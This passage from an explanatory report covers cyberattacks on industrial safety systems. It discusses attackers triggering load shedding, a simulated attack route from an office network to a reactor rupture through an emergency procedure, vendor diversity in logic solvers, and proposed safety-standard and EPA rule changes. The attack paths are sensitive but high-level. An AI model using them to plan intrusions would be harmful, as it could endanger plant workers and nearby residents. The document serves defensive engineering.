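Attackers could also target the automatic systems that cut off customers to save a grid. Freeman and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger this load shedding directly, or trick operators into doing it by feeding them false data. They also note that a utility using one supplier's devices at every site may not have enough staff to repair them all after an attack.

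Plant designers can make this kind of attack less useful. A hard-wired timer that allows one restart an hour would protect a turbine from rapid starts and stops. Requiring two pressure switches to agree before a shutdown would prevent a single false signal from causing one, but a single stuck switch could then block a necessary shutdown. An unnecessary shutdown is clearly better than a missed one for the reactor, where the pressure can rise within minutes. Requiring two switches to agree may be justified for a water pump with two days of supply in the tower.

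### When the response opens a door

What staff do after a fault can also help an attacker, Podder and colleagues found in their October 2026 *Safety Graph* paper. They simulated a plant using a version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case in chemical engineering, connected to a small network of virtual machines. They modelled 32 faults and used safety manuals to write out the five or six steps of the safety response to each, about 190 in all.

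A planning program then searched for any route from a break-in on the office network to a ruptured reactor. The route it found depended on the procedure for a faulty pressure sensor, which required staff to check the controller's program from an engineering workstation that was normally off the network. Connecting the workstation exposed it to the intruder.

The route disappeared when the researchers kept the workstation isolated during the check. It also disappeared when staff skipped the check, but that would leave a real fault uninvestigated. The practical advice is to prepare an isolated workstation in advance.

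The search took 0.8 seconds, and models five times larger in every respect took minutes. A plant could therefore test each of its emergency procedures this way if experts first described them accurately. The method assumes that each step of a response has a fixed result, but people make mistakes under stress. The simulated sequence that led to rupture included the failure of a sensor used for pressure relief. A spring-loaded valve has no such sensor, so the experiment does not show that an intruder could have stopped such a valve from working.

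### Separate or combined systems

Many suppliers sell one controller for both normal operation and safety functions. De Salis explains that manufacturers save money by producing more of the same unit, and that owners need fewer kinds of spare part. A combined system can also give operators a more complete view on one screen.

Separation forces an intruder to break into two systems, and it also lets the owner concentrate on a small part of the plant. In the offshore case, only a few parts of the SIS needed high security, so Iaiani and colleagues suggest putting those in small zones with their own defences. They add that barriers between systems that need to work together can make failures more likely, and that an owner should weigh this before dividing them.

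The decision to separate the two systems therefore depends on what the safety function needs from the control system. The reactor's SIS can close the feed valve alone, so the case for separating it is strong. If it also had to start the emergency cooling through the control system, separation could stop the cooling from starting. A dedicated wire from the SIS to the cooling pump would solve that problem without a network connection. Marszal wants one team to assess both systems together, which is possible even if they are built separately.

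Owners face a similar choice within the SIS if it has two channels that can each stop the feed. Using a different make of logic solver in each channel protects the vessel better but makes it easier for an attacker to interrupt production. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of holding a usable flaw in any given make. If both channels use identical units, the attacker has a 10% chance of being able to disable both. If they use two makes whose flaws are unrelated, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that the attacker can force a shutdown rises from 10% to 19%, because either channel can shut the reactor down.

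De Salis gives an example of the maintenance errors that variety can cause. An engineer replaced a broken safety controller with one of another make, certified to the same SIL. A week later, a government inspector asked how he had changed the proof-test interval for the new model, and the engineer had not known he needed to. De Salis still favours variety, and criticises a revision of British guidance for stating "no special requirements" on diversity. For the reactor, one digital channel and one analogue channel would be a better pair than two digital makes, because the analogue channel would still work if an AI search found flaws in both makes.

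### What standards could require

Two official guidance documents already cover some of this, though neither requires owners to install anything. The 2017 version of ISA's technical report on SIS security includes a step in which assessors identify accidents whose cause and barriers are all "hackable". Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* recommends engineering changes that limit or eliminate what a sophisticated attacker could achieve.

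IEC 61511 could turn that step into a duty. No committee has proposed the following wording, which is an illustration:

> If an intruder could cause an accident and defeat every safeguard against it through software, and the accident could kill people outside the site, the owner shall add a safeguard that does not depend on software. If none is practicable, the owner shall record the reasons and the other measures that protect those people.

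In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to make companies search for inherently safer technology, because it thought hazard analysis teams already suggested such changes. It reversed that position in 2024. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) explains that the new rule required refineries, chemical manufacturers and some other plants to analyse safer alternatives at least every five years. Some of them, such as refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make fuel, also had to adopt at least one measure.

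In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed limiting the analysis to newly designed and built processes. Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) still listed this as a proposal in April. The summary published by the Office of Management and Budget gives "eliminating unnecessary burdens" as one aim of the proposal. According to the law firm Williams Mullen, critics complain that parts of the 2024 rule duplicate workplace safety regulations and exceed EPA's powers. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, says the rule would save lives and prevent evacuations.

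The dispute was about chemical accidents in general, but a duty aimed at cyberattacks would raise the same arguments about cost. The illustrative clause should cost less than the 2024 rule because it covers far fewer accidents, but older plants would still bear most of the cost. Some security specialists may also object. Kenexis expects them to doubt that replacing a networked device with a spring properly addresses a cyber risk, and it agrees that plants still need ordinary security measures.

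The wording would also have to be strict about what counts as a safeguard. The 2024 rule let companies choose a combination of active equipment and procedures, so a refinery could apparently have complied by adding another software-based trip and a new operating procedure.
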